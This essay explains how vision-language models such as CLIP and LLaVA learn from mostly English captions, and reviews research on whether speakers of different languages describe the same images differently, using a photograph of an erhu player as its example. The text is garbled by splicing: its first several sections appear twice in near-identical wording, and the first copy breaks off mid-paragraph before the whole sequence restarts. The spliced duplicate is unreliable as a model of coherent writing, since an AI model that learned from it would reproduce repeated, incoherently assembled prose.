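# Language bias in vision-language models and the misreading of culturally specific images

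## How a vision-language model learns to match pictures and words

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and matches them, describes the images or answers questions about them. People use these models to search picture archives, to get descriptions of photographs they cannot see, and to ask a chat assistant about something they have just photographed. The models learn what pictures show largely from the words people have put next to pictures, and most of those words have been in English. A common criticism is that English-dominated training makes the models misread objects, dress, rituals and gestures from other cultures. Whether this is true depends a good deal on how the models learn.

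The example here is a photograph of a woman sitting on a stage and playing an erhu, a Chinese instrument with two strings, a long thin neck and a small sound box that rests on her left thigh. Python skin covers the front of the box, and the hair of the bow runs between the strings instead of over them. English speakers sometimes call the erhu a Chinese violin. A model might also call it a Chinese violin, or just a violin, for any of several quite different reasons.

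### One space for images and captions

The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its text encoder does the same for a caption. Both lists have the same length, so each defines a direction in one shared space, and a simple calculation called cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions match.

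The directions are arbitrary at first, and training adjusts them one batch at a time. Each of CLIP's batches held 32,768 real pairs, which gave about 1.07 billion possible combinations of one image with one caption. In contrastive training, the program computes the similarity for every combination and adjusts both encoders so that it rises for the real pairs and falls for all the others. Radford and colleagues had first tried to make the model predict the exact words of each caption, which is hard because the text beside a picture may be a description, a comment or something only loosely related. Training the model to pick the right caption from a set took much less computation.

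Suppose the caption of the erhu photograph is "erhu soloist, Beijing". Training pulls the picture's embedding towards that text and away from the other captions in the batch, which might describe dogs, kitchens or a violin recital. After enough pairs like this, pictures showing the thin neck and little box end up near the word "erhu". If the caption is instead "woman playing a traditional instrument", the picture moves towards that phrase, and nothing in the pair rewards the encoder for detecting two strings or python skin. If people caption both the erhu and the jinghu, a smaller relative that accompanies Peking opera, as "Chinese violin", training pulls pictures of both instruments towards the same point.

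The encoder can still represent the difference between the two instruments. Other captions may distinguish them, and their shapes differ whatever they are called. Contrastive training rewards the encoder for learning the distinctions that captions make, but it doesn't prevent the encoder from learning others.

Once trained, CLIP can also label a picture by choosing, from a list of candidate words, the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's (zero-shot classification). Whoever writes the list therefore decides which labels are possible.

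### Attaching the encoder to a language model

CLIP can match pictures with text, but it cannot write text itself. To build a model that writes about pictures, developers connect an image encoder to a base language model, which has already been trained on text alone. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a design that many others copied. Its model, LLaVA, connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model called Vicuna. The encoder divides the picture into patches and produces an embedding for each. A small layer called the projector converts these embeddings into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted embeddings in sequence, along with the user's question, and writes an answer the way it would continue any other text.

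The projector learns its conversion during the fusion stage, which had two steps for LLaVA. Liu and colleagues first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, using 595,000 image-text pairs; the task was to reproduce each picture's caption. They then unfroze the language model and trained it together with the projector on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about images. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so if its output did not distinguish an erhu from a jinghu, no later step could recover the difference from the picture, and the language model would have to guess from the stage, the dress or the question.

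Most models are now built by updating the encoder and the language model together, as Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. Some have no separate encoder at all, and *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) analyses several of these whose weights are public. Lee and colleagues returned to the older design, placing a projector of 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) between a frozen encoder of about 400 million and a frozen language model of 743 billion. The language side of that model is roughly 1,600 times the size of the visual side. This difference alone does not settle which side causes the model to answer "violin", but it makes the language side an obvious candidate.

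### Where language enters

Language affects which images are collected before any training starts. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues looked for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. They began the list with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, then added pairs of words that often occur together, the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles, and the entries of WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A concert photograph captioned "erhu" has a fair chance of matching a query. The same photograph on a Chinese website, captioned only 二胡, has very little chance, and if it matches no query, the model never receives it. The choice of query language therefore creates gaps in the image data, which is one reason people so often confuse language bias with missing images.

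Most captions began as alt-text, the short text that a web page carries for each image, which people wrote for customers, readers or search engines. A newer kind of training text comes from other models. To produce LLaVA's conversations, Liu and colleagues gave a text-only version of GPT-4 each image's captions and a list of objects with their positions, and had it write as if it were looking at the picture. If neither the captions nor the list mentioned an erhu, GPT-4 had no basis for mentioning one. Lee and colleagues had a model called Kimi-K3 write questions and answers from the images themselves. This avoids the gaps in human captions but passes Kimi-K3's habits of description on to the model trained on its text.

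Before it is trained on any images, the base language model has already learned from text, for example, that violins go with orchestras and erhus with Chinese opera, and how common each word is. Lee and colleagues call the language model "the prior" when they discuss what it answers without the image. They repeat each test without the image to measure what the image contributes. The languages in the model's text training can differ from those in the fusion stage, when it is trained on images paired with text. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (Manea and Libovický, 2025) lists eight languages in text training for Meta's Llama 3.2 and one in image-text training. Such a model may discuss an erhu in German even though its developers trained it to connect images only with English.

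The prompt comes last. A user can ask about the photograph in English or in Chinese, and the question may carry assumptions of its own ("What kind of violin is this?"). Changing the prompt language is easy, and *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers on culture and language technology, describes it as a common way to probe a model and to nudge it towards culturally fitting behaviour. But the model has already been trained by then, so a prompt can bring out an association that the model already has but cannot supply the photographs that a list of English queries missed.

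### Naming, mentioning and interpreting

"Cultural perception" is a loose phrase, and at least three abilities go by that name.

The simplest task is naming the object, and a name can be more or less specific. If a picture shows an erhu, "violin" is wrong, while "a bowed string instrument" is correct but tells the user little. *CultureVLM* (2025) describes a test that requires a specific name. One of its questions shows a performance and asks which of four kinds of Chinese opera it is, without offering the broader correct answer, "Chinese opera", as an option.

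When people are asked to describe an image rather than name what it shows, there is no single right answer. One person might begin with the musician, another with the hall, a third with the instrument. The salience of a thing in an image is the likelihood that speakers mention it when they describe the image. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) draw on a related idea, "aboutness", which refers to the topics that a culture treats as relevant or prioritizes. By this standard, an accurate caption can still fail a Chinese reader if it leaves out what that reader would have mentioned first.

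Interpreting what a scene means is a separate task. In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) borrow a scheme from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who distinguished literal description, recognition of familiar symbols, and interpretation that ties the image to a worldview and a history. They give the example of a hand with thumb and forefinger joined in a circle. Anyone can describe the hand, but the gesture means "OK" in the United States and is a serious insult in Turkey or Brazil. With the erhu, interpretation might involve working out whether the woman is giving a conservatory recital or accompanying an opera, and what an audience would take from either. Yadav and colleagues complain that tests of cultural knowledge too often stop at the label. In one such test, CVQA, the questions about a photograph of a rice cake cover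 its name and when people in the Philippines usually sell it, but not who makes it or whether it has a religious significance.

Interpreting an image also requires both visual recognition and background knowledge. *CultureVLM* follows its opera question by asking which instrument traditionally accompanies the art form. The answer is the jinghu, which a model that cannot process images could give if the prompt named Peking opera. A wrong answer may therefore come from misreading the picture or from missing background knowledge.

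The distinction changes what counts as a mistake. Manea and Libovický describe a tension between language neutrality, where a model should recognize a dog as a dog in any language, and cultural awareness, where the associations of "dog" should vary. If a model calls the instrument in the same picture an "erhu" when asked in Chinese and a "violin" when asked in English, one of the answers is wrong, but if its two descriptions only mention different things first, both may be fine.

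### Country and language as stand-ins

Researchers cannot use culture directly as a variable in an experiment, so they use a proxy, a recorded attribute that stands in for it. Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on culture in text-only language models and found none that explicitly defined the word. Region served as the proxy in 37 of them, language in 35, and both together in 17. Studies of images use similar proxies. *See It from My Perspective* (2024), for instance, compares scores on Western and East Asian examples, and *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts by region because its source datasets record region in their metadata.

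Country and language are imperfect proxies for culture. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) observe in *Culture is Not Trivia* that nations are political units that contain many ways of life, and that the name of a language usually means its standard variety. They add that a fixed test set stays the same while the culture changes. Languages also cross borders. Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh and in the Indian states of West Bengal, Tripura and Assam, and *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026), which tests models on five regional varieties, warns against treating even those five as complete. For the erhu, the label "China" covers both the conservatory soloist and the teenager who has never touched the instrument, but misses the Taiwanese black metal band Chthonic, which plays one on stage.

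I would not throw the proxies out on this account, and few researchers do.

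## How a vision-language model learns to match pictures and words

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and matches them, describes the images or answers questions about them. People use them to search picture archives, to get descriptions of photographs they cannot see, and to ask a chat assistant about something they have just photographed. The models learn what pictures show largely from the words that people have put next to pictures, and most of those words have been English. Critics often argue that this English-dominated training makes the models misread objects, dress, rituals and gestures from other cultures. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on how the models learn.

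The example here is a photograph of a woman sitting on a stage and playing an erhu, a Chinese instrument with two strings, a long thin neck and a small sound box that rests on her left thigh. Python skin covers the front of the box, and the bow hair runs between the strings instead of over them. English speakers sometimes call the erhu a Chinese violin. A model might also call it a Chinese violin, or just a violin, for any of several quite different reasons.

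### One space for images and captions

The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its text encoder does the same for a caption. Both lists contain the same number of values, so each defines a direction in one shared space, and cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions align.

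At first the directions are arbitrary, and training adjusts them one batch at a time. Each of CLIP's batches held 32,768 real pairs of an image and its caption, out of about 1.07 billion possible combinations. In this method, called contrastive training, the training program computes the similarity for every combination and adjusts both encoders so that it rises for the real pairs and falls for all the others. Radford and colleagues had first tried to make the model predict the exact words of each caption. That is hard because the text beside a picture may be a description, a comment or something only loosely related, so they switched to the easier task of picking the right caption from a set of captions.

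Suppose the caption of the erhu photograph reads "erhu soloist, Beijing". Training pulls the picture's embedding towards that text and away from the other captions in the batch, which might describe dogs, kitchens or a violin recital. After enough pairs like this, pictures showing the thin neck and the little box end up near the word "erhu". If the caption instead reads "woman playing a traditional instrument", training pulls the picture towards that phrase, and this pair doesn't reward the encoder for registering two strings or python skin. If people write "Chinese violin" under pictures of both the erhu and the jinghu, a smaller, related instrument that accompanies Peking opera, training pulls both instruments towards the same spot.

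The encoder can still represent the difference between the two instruments. Other captions may distinguish them, and their shapes differ whatever they are called. Contrastive training rewards the encoder for learning the distinctions that captions make, but does not prevent it from learning others.

Once trained, CLIP can label a picture by choosing, from a list of candidate words, the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's (zero-shot classification). Whoever writes the list therefore decides which categories the model can choose from.

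### Attaching the encoder to a language model

CLIP can match pictures with text but cannot write, so to build a model that talks about pictures, developers connect an image encoder to a base language model, which has already learned from text alone. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential example, LLaVA, which joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model called Vicuna. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and produces an embedding for each. A small connecting layer, the projector, converts these embeddings into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then takes the sequence of converted embeddings together with the user's question and writes an answer the way it would continue any other text.

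The projector learns its conversion during the fusion stage, which had two steps for LLaVA. Liu and colleagues first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, using 595,000 image-text pairs. The task was to reproduce each caption from its picture. Then they unfroze the language model and trained it and the projector together on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about images. The encoder stayed frozen throughout. If its output did not already distinguish an erhu from a jinghu, no later step could recover the difference from the picture, and the language model would have to guess from the stage setting, the dress or the question.

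Most current models are now made by updating the encoder and the language model together, as Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. Some have no separate encoder at all, and *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) analyses models of this kind whose weights are public. Lee and colleagues returned to the older design, with a projector of 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) between a frozen encoder of about 400 million and a frozen language model of 743 billion. The language side of that model is roughly 1,600 times the size of the visual side. This makes the language side an obvious place to look for the cause when a model wrongly answers "violin", although size alone does not show that the cause is there.

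### Where language enters

Language affects which images a model learns from before training starts, because developers can use text to decide which images to collect. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues looked for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. They began the list with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, then added pairs of words that often occur together, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and the entries of WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A concert photograph captioned "erhu" has a fair chance of matching a query on such a list. The same photograph on a Chinese website, captioned only 二胡, has very little chance, and without a match it never enters the training data. The choice of query language can therefore leave a gap in the images, which is one reason people often confuse language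 bias with a lack of images.

Most captions began as alt-text, the short text that a web page carries for each image, written for customers, readers or search engines. A newer kind of training text comes from other models. To produce LLaVA's conversations, Liu and colleagues gave a text-only version of GPT-4 each image's captions and a list of objects with their positions, and had it write as if it were looking at the picture. If neither the captions nor the list mentioned an erhu, GPT-4 had no basis for including one. Lee and colleagues had a model called Kimi-K3 write questions and answers from the images themselves. This avoids the gaps in human captions but passes one model's habits of description on to another.

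Before it receives any pictures, the base language model has already learned from text which things go together, such as violins with orchestras and erhus with Chinese opera, and how common each word is. Lee and colleagues call this model "the prior" when discussing what it answers without the image, and they repeat their tests without the image to measure what the picture contributes. The languages the model learned from text can differ from those used in the fusion stage. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (Manea and Libovický, 2025) counts them separately, and for Meta's Llama 3.2 it lists eight languages in text training and one in image-text training. Such a model may discuss an erhu in German even though its developers taught it to connect pictures only with English.

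The prompt comes last. A user can ask about the photograph in English or in Chinese, and the question may carry assumptions ("What kind of violin is this?"). Changing the prompt language takes little effort, and *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers on culture and language technology, describes it as a common way both to probe a model and to nudge it towards culturally fitting behaviour. But because the model is already trained, a prompt can only bring out associations the model already has, and cannot supply the photographs that a list of English queries missed.

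### Naming, mentioning and interpreting

"Cultural perception" is a loose phrase, and at least three abilities go by that name.

The simplest task is naming the object. A model that calls an erhu a "violin" is wrong, but a correct answer can still be too general to help the user much, such as "a bowed string instrument". *CultureVLM* (2025) describes a test that requires a more specific answer. One of its questions shows a performance and asks which of four kinds of Chinese opera it is, so "Chinese opera", though true, is not an option.

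Describing an image, unlike naming an object in it, has no single right answer. One person might begin with the musician, another with the hall, a third with the instrument. A thing's salience is how likely speakers are to mention it when they describe an image. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) draws on a related idea, "aboutness", the topics that a culture treats as relevant or gives priority. By this standard, an accurate caption can still fail a Chinese reader if it leaves out what that reader would have mentioned first.

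Explaining what a scene means is another task. Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, borrow a scheme from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who distinguished literal description, recognition of familiar symbols, and interpretation that ties the image to a worldview and a history. One of their examples is a hand with thumb and forefinger joined in a circle. A viewer can describe the gesture without knowing that it means "OK" in the United States and is a serious insult in Turkey or Brazil. For the woman with the erhu, interpretation might involve whether she is giving a conservatory recital or accompanying an opera, and what an audience would take from either. Yadav and colleagues criticize tests of cultural knowledge for too often stopping at the label. They cite a photograph of a rice cake from one such test, CVQA, where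 the questions cover the cake's name and when people in the Philippines usually sell it, but not who makes it or whether it has religious significance.

Interpreting an image also takes both recognition and background knowledge. *CultureVLM* follows its opera question with one about which instrument traditionally accompanies the art form. The answer is the jinghu, which a text-only model could give if it were told the art form was Peking opera. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model misread the picture or that it didn't know the fact.

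What counts as a mistake depends on which ability is being considered. Manea and Libovický describe a tension between language neutrality, where a model recognizes a dog in a picture whatever the language, and cultural awareness, where the associations of "dog" appropriately vary. If a model answers "erhu" to a Chinese question and "violin" to the same question in English about the same picture, one of the answers is wrong, but its Chinese and English descriptions may both be fine even if they put different things first.

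### Country and language as stand-ins

Researchers cannot put "culture" into an experiment directly, so they use a proxy, a recorded attribute that stands in for it. Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on culture in text-only language models and found none that explicitly defined "culture". Region served as the proxy in 37 of them, language in 35, and both together in 17. Research on images uses similar proxies. For example, *See It from My Perspective* (2024) compares scores on Western and East Asian examples, and *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts by region because its source datasets record region in their metadata.

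Country and language labels miss much of a culture. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) observe in *Culture is Not Trivia* that nations are political units containing many ways of life, that the name of a language usually means its standard variety, and that a fixed test set does not change as the culture does. Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh and also in West Bengal, Tripura and part of Assam in India. *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026) tests models on five regional varieties and warns against treating even those five as the whole. The label "China" covers both an erhu soloist and a teenager who has never touched the instrument, but it misses the Taiwanese black metal band Chthonic, whose music features an erhu.

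The proxies are still worth using. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls them "partial windows", which seems about right, and Adilazuarda and colleagues think the crude contrast between Western and other data is sociologically problematic but useful in practice. In studies of language bias, though, language is a poor label for culture because it is also the suspected cause. A study that compares Chinese questions about Chinese pictures with English questions about American ones changes the language and the pictures at once. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* avoids this by testing only in English, but acknowledges that the gaps it measures may not match what speakers of a concept's own language would meet. Adding languages would create another problem, since models already do better in some than in others whatever the topic.

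### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case against English-dominated training runs like this:

1. Speakers of different languages describe the same image differently.
2. Training gives English words, and images with English captions, the most weight.
3. Models take over the categories and associations in that text.
4. They therefore misread culturally specific images, in ways that more varied language would reduce.

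One could check the claims about speakers and about training data without running a model. Both could be true and the conclusion still false if the image encoder learns the relevant differences from the pictures despite the captions.

Speakers' descriptions differ mostly in what stands out to them, whereas a "misreading" usually means a wrong name or a wrong interpretation. English and Chinese speakers might mention different parts of the concert photograph without either group ever mistaking an erhu for a violin. Captions are the most likely link between the two, because if English writers tend to leave the instrument unnamed, a model gets fewer chances to learn its name.

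The final premise matters most because it proposes both a cause and a remedy. Suppose a model labels an erhu as a violin. Its training data may have included plenty of erhu photographs captioned "violin" or "fiddle", in which case better captions for the same photographs, in Chinese or in more careful English, should help. Or the data may have included only a handful of erhus against many thousands of violins, in which case new captions would do little and the model needs more pictures of erhus, whatever the language of their captions. Both faults can also have one origin, such as a list of English queries that misses the Chinese websites where most of the erhu photographs are. Because the model's output is the same in all these cases, an experiment can distinguish them only by holding the pictures fixed while changing the words, or the reverse.

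## How speakers of different languages describe the same picture

Researchers test the first of the four premises, that speakers of different languages describe the same image differently, by showing one photograph to speakers of several languages and comparing what they write. Interpreting the differences is the hard part. Suppose Chinese captions of the concert photograph mention an erhu and English ones don't. The English writers may have no word for the instrument, may have a word but not think it worth using, or may have looked mostly at the woman's face and barely noticed what she was holding. Only the last would be a difference in perception, and it is the hardest to establish.

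### Missing words and unmentioned things

A language has a lexical gap when it lacks an ordinary word for something that another language names. English borrowed "erhu", but it has no everyday word for huqin, the family of Chinese bowed instruments that includes the erhu and the jinghu. An English speaker can still notice that the two look alike but needs a phrase to say so, and a caption writer in a hurry may leave it out.

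Speakers also choose among the words they have. The same object can be called an armchair, a chair or a piece of furniture, and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued in 1976 that people prefer the middle, or basic-level, category, here "chair". An English speaker who writes "violin" under the concert photograph may be choosing the nearest basic-level word. Someone who grew up with Chinese opera might find "erhu" just as ordinary a word.

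In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, Berger and Ponti (2024) measure the salience of a thing in an image as the share of the image's captions in a given language that mention it. For a photograph of Balinese dancers, both Indonesian captions mention dancers, so "dancer" has a salience of 1 in Indonesian. Only one of the three Dutch captions does, which gives 1/3. A second Dutch caption mentions "two people in costume", so the Dutch figure for the broader category "person" is 2/3. The low Dutch score for "dancer" is not evidence that Dutch speakers failed to see dancers, since one caption used a more general word and another left the people out.

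### Where people look

In 2001, Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett showed animated underwater scenes to Japanese and American participants and asked them to describe what they had seen. The Americans usually began with a large fish in the foreground (Nisbett, in The University Record, *East, West cultures may see things differently, says ISR researcher*). The Japanese said 60% more about the background, such as the rocks and the colour of the water (Chua, Boland and Nisbett, 2005, *Cultural variation in eye movements during scene perception*). In a second test, participants had to recognize animals they had seen earlier. Both groups did equally well when an animal appeared against its original background, but the Americans did better than the Japanese when the background was new. One explanation is that the Japanese had memorized the animal and background together.

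Chua and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier experiments could not show whether the groups differed in seeing, remembering or reporting. They therefore tracked the eye movements of 21 American and 24 Chinese graduate students, who looked at 36 photographs for three seconds each and rated how much they liked them. The groups' eye movements were similar for the first 300 to 400 milliseconds. Overall, the Americans looked at the main object 118 milliseconds sooner, and the Chinese looked more often at the background.

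Later studies have had mixed results. Čeněk, Tsai and Šašinka (2020), in *Cultural variations in global and local attention and eye-movement patterns*, compared Czech and Taiwanese students and found some of the expected differences in where they looked. The groups did not clearly differ on another standard test, which asks people to identify either a large number or the small numbers that form it. Results on the two tests were also uncorrelated, although they should have been correlated if both reflected one cultural style of attention. Hakim, Simons and colleagues (2017), in *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?*, repeated three well-known tests with a larger sample and a plan registered in advance, and reported little evidence of consistent differences between American students and Asian students living in the United States.

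The largest of these studies is Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues' *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries* (2024), with 993 students. It showed no clear East–West divide, and the Filipino results closely resembled the Slovak ones, according to the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that "Western" respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026). However, Taiwan was the only East Asian country in the sample, and the tasks used simple shapes and characters. Neither this study nor the one by Hakim and colleagues included a scene-description task.

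An experiment by Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014), in *When Is Perception Top-Down and When Is It Not?*, is more informative about captions. They showed videos of underwater scenes to Canadian and Japanese students. When the students only watched, both groups looked mostly at the fish, and their eye movements did not differ significantly. Other students knew beforehand that they would have to describe each video for a minute. Among these students, the Japanese looked longer at the background and less at the fish than the Canadians did. They also mentioned the background in their first sentence more often, an average of 4.57 times over eight videos compared with 2.74 for the Canadians.

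Senzaki and colleagues made the fish brighter and faster than in the original scenes, which may have drawn everyone's eyes to them in the watching condition. But the fish were the same in both conditions, so the task seems to have made the difference. People apparently look for what they expect to describe. Caption writers know they will have to describe the picture, so captions could differ between languages even if speakers who are just looking see much the same thing.

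Miyamoto, Nisbett and Masuda (2006), in *Culture and the Physical Environment*, sampled street scenes from small, medium and large cities in Japan and the United States, and found that the Japanese scenes were more ambiguous and contained more elements. Such surroundings may train people to attend to context. Ueda and Komiya (2012), in *Cultural Adaptation of Visual Attention*, tested this idea by showing people either Japanese or American scenes and then neutral pictures, such as a dog in a park. People's eyes moved over a wider area than before after they saw the Japanese scenes, but the American scenes had no significant effect.

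### Seven languages, one set of photographs

In *Crossmodal-3600*, Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2022) had people caption the same 3,600 photographs in 36 languages. Professional annotators, usually native speakers, worked in batches of 15 photographs. They first rated English captions written by a model, then described the same images in their own language with the English captions hidden. The procedure was meant to produce a common style without translation, but the annotators still had some freedom in what they described. For a photograph of a row of old cars in the Porsche Museum in Stuttgart, a Spanish caption mentions the number 42 on one of the cars and a Thai caption calls the cars convertibles, details that are not in the English captions.

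The most direct test of the premise is *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025), which uses this dataset's captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. GPT-4 translated the captions into English so that the same software could analyse them all. Another language model then turned each caption into a scene graph, which lists the objects mentioned, their attributes and the relations between them. For example, "A woman plays an erhu" gives two objects and one relation. "A seated musician on a stage" adds the stage as an object, "seated" as an attribute and a relation between musician and stage. The software merges "woman" and "musician" if it identifies them as the same thing.

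Ye and colleagues combined the graphs from several captions of each image and counted what was in them. If the combined graphs contain more when the captions are in three languages than when they are in one, speakers of those languages mention different things. They ran the same comparison on captions from two AI systems, LLaVA and Google's Vertex captioning service, and on captions they collected from 20 people.

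| Captions | Combined set | Baseline | Objects | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Crossmodal-3600 | Any three languages | One language, average of seven | +46.0% | +66.1% | +66.8% |
| People, Crossmodal-3600 | English, French, Chinese | English only | +43% | +56% | +86% |
| LLaVA | English, French, Chinese | English only | +35.2% | +28.0% | +45.6% |
| Vertex | English, French, Chinese | English only | +13.2% | +16.6% | +37.1% |
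| 20 people | English and Japanese | English and more English | +8.4% | +7.7% | +6.5% |

Ye and colleagues present the figures in the top row as gains over English-only captions, but the figures match the averages across all seven languages. The row below gives the comparison with English alone, calculated from the same results. The gains are large in both rows, but probably overstated. Crossmodal-3600 has exactly two English captions for each image, so it can't provide a set of three. If the comparison set two English captions against three in different languages, part of the gain would come from the extra caption. The AI systems supplied the same number of captions in every language, and the gains for their captions are smaller.

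Two people describing a picture in the same language will also mention different things. The bottom row of the table accounts for this best because it compares adding Japanese captions with adding more English ones. Ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan described 30 images. English speakers described unattended luggage beside some tables in one image, while Japanese speakers described a man sitting in a lobby full of luggage. In another, English speakers described a cat lying on its back in an armchair, and Japanese speakers also mentioned the owl on the cushion beside it. The extra gain from a second language was 6.5 to 8.4%. The study was small and its participants differed in country as well as language, but an effect of under a tenth is more believable than one of a half or two thirds.

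### Translation and shared captions

These findings depend on the translations into English, since an object added or lost in translation would count as a difference between languages. Ye and colleagues asked 15 native speakers to rate GPT-4's translations. The speakers gave them an average of 4.68 out of 5 and judged that they kept 98.42% of the important visual information. However, they rated only translations of captions by LLaVA or Vertex, and people's captions may be harder to translate. Ye and colleagues also repeated one measurement without translation, using software that compares sentences across languages, and mixed-language sets of captions again covered a wider range than single-language sets.

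Ye and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to guess a translated caption's original language. It was right 16.43% of the time, compared with 14.29% for random guessing among the seven languages. They conclude that translation left no telltale traces. But if speakers of the seven languages described pictures in strikingly different ways, the classifier should also have been able to identify the language from the captions' content. So any differences must be faint in a single caption and appear only across thousands. Ye and colleagues describe their claim as one about distributions and warn against assuming that all speakers of a language describe the world alike.

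Critics can also object that every annotator could read English and had just read English captions of the same images. For most languages this should make the differences smaller, because the captions gave the writers a common model to follow. The writers also shared written guidelines for identifying the main object, then its activity, its attributes and the background. Speakers who had never seen an English caption might differ more.

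English may be an exception because its annotators, unlike the Japanese ones, could reuse wording from the captions on the previous screen. English captions in Crossmodal-3600 mention the fewest objects of the seven languages, 2.59 per image compared with 3.41 for Japanese. If seeing those captions encouraged English annotators to be brief, adding other languages would look more valuable than it is.

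Scene graph comparisons also depend on how the software handles different names for the same object. If a French caption calls an instrument a violin and a Chinese one calls it an erhu, the software may merge the two names and hide the disagreement, or it may count two instruments where there is one. Ye and colleagues tried to rule out inflated counts using Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have listed the objects in each picture. Vertex captions in English, French and Chinese covered 23.9% more of the listed objects than three English captions did, so the extra material did not come only from splitting objects into parts, such as a tree into trunk and branches. However, this result doesn't show that the captions named objects such as the erhu correctly.

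### From people's captions to a model's

LLaVA produces the same embeddings for a picture whatever language the user writes in, so any difference between its English and French captions must arise after the image encoder, which human captions can't show. Ye and colleagues also found that one model's captions in several languages mentioned 92.4% as many objects as English captions from several models. Changing the language therefore varied the content almost as much as changing the model.

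On average, captions in two different languages shared only 63.1% of objects and 39.5% of relations. Ye and colleagues discuss these figures alongside the human captions, but their supplementary results show that the figures come from Vertex captions. English captions shared more objects with German ones (2.34 per image) than with Korean ones (2.02). The figures would be easier to interpret if compared with the overlap between two separate sets of English captions, which would also be incomplete.

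The third premise of the argument is that a model picks up the patterns in the captions it learns from, and Ye and colleagues tested this next. They fine-tuned seven copies of GIT, a captioning model, each on one language's captions for 1,800 of the photographs, and an eighth copy on a mixture. All the captions were in English translation. They tested the eight copies on the other 1,800 photographs with SPICE, which scores how far two captions agree on objects, attributes and relations. With captions written by people, the copy trained on a language scored highest on that language's captions for six of the seven languages, while the mixture did best on Chinese. For example, the copy trained on Japanese captions scored 0.154 against new Japanese captions, and the copy trained on English ones scored 0.129.

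The pattern is even clearer for AI-written captions, but the paper prints identical scores for LLaVA and Vertex in the five languages they share, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The human captions alone show that a model can learn habits of description even after translation has removed the foreign words. It is less certain that these habits belong to a whole language community, because the same pool of annotators wrote the training and test captions. A copy of the model trained on Japanese captions may have learned the writing habits of a particular group of professionals in that pool.

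### What everyone mentions

Berger and Ponti also used Crossmodal-3600, but with more languages and to study which things speakers mention. They covered 31 of the 36 languages, leaving out Bengali, Maori, Cusco Quechua, Swahili and Telugu because machine translation handles them poorly. Their software linked the nouns in each translated caption to categories in WordNet. They also checked by hand which of 25 broad categories, such as animals, furniture and musical instruments, appear in each photograph, so a low score for a category means that people left out things they could see.

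Speakers of different languages mention many of the same things. On average across languages, captions mention animals in 69% of the pictures that contain them, food in 67% and people in 66%. Speakers of all the languages tend to ignore bags (11%), clocks and watches (9%) and jewellery (7%). They differ most in how often they mention the sky, plants and mountains, which are usually in the background. Speakers also mention more similar things if they live near each other or if their languages belong to the same family, but the correlations are weak (0.34 for distance and 0.26 for family).

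To compare English and Japanese more closely, Berger and Ponti used a much larger set of about 120,000 photographs, each with around five captions in each language. About 2,100 people wrote the Japanese captions, so the habits of individual writers are much less likely to skew the results. Japanese captions mention clothing about twice as often as English ones, and body parts one and a half times as often. English captions mention writing implements twice as often, and buildings, furniture and bodies of water around 1.3 to 1.4 times as often. Japanese captions also mention musical instruments 1.32 times as often, but that difference is not statistically significant.

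English speakers mention buildings, furniture and water more, and these are often part of the setting. Japanese speakers mention clothing and body parts more, and these usually belong to the person in the middle of the picture. This does not fit what Masuda and Nisbett found with their fish scenes. Different instructions may account for some of it, since the English writers were told to skip unimportant details and the Japanese writers were not. But clothing and body parts also had the highest Japanese-to-English ratios in Crossmodal-3600, where everybody worked from the same instructions. English and Japanese speakers do seem to mention different things, but it is too simple to say that Japanese speakers describe the context.

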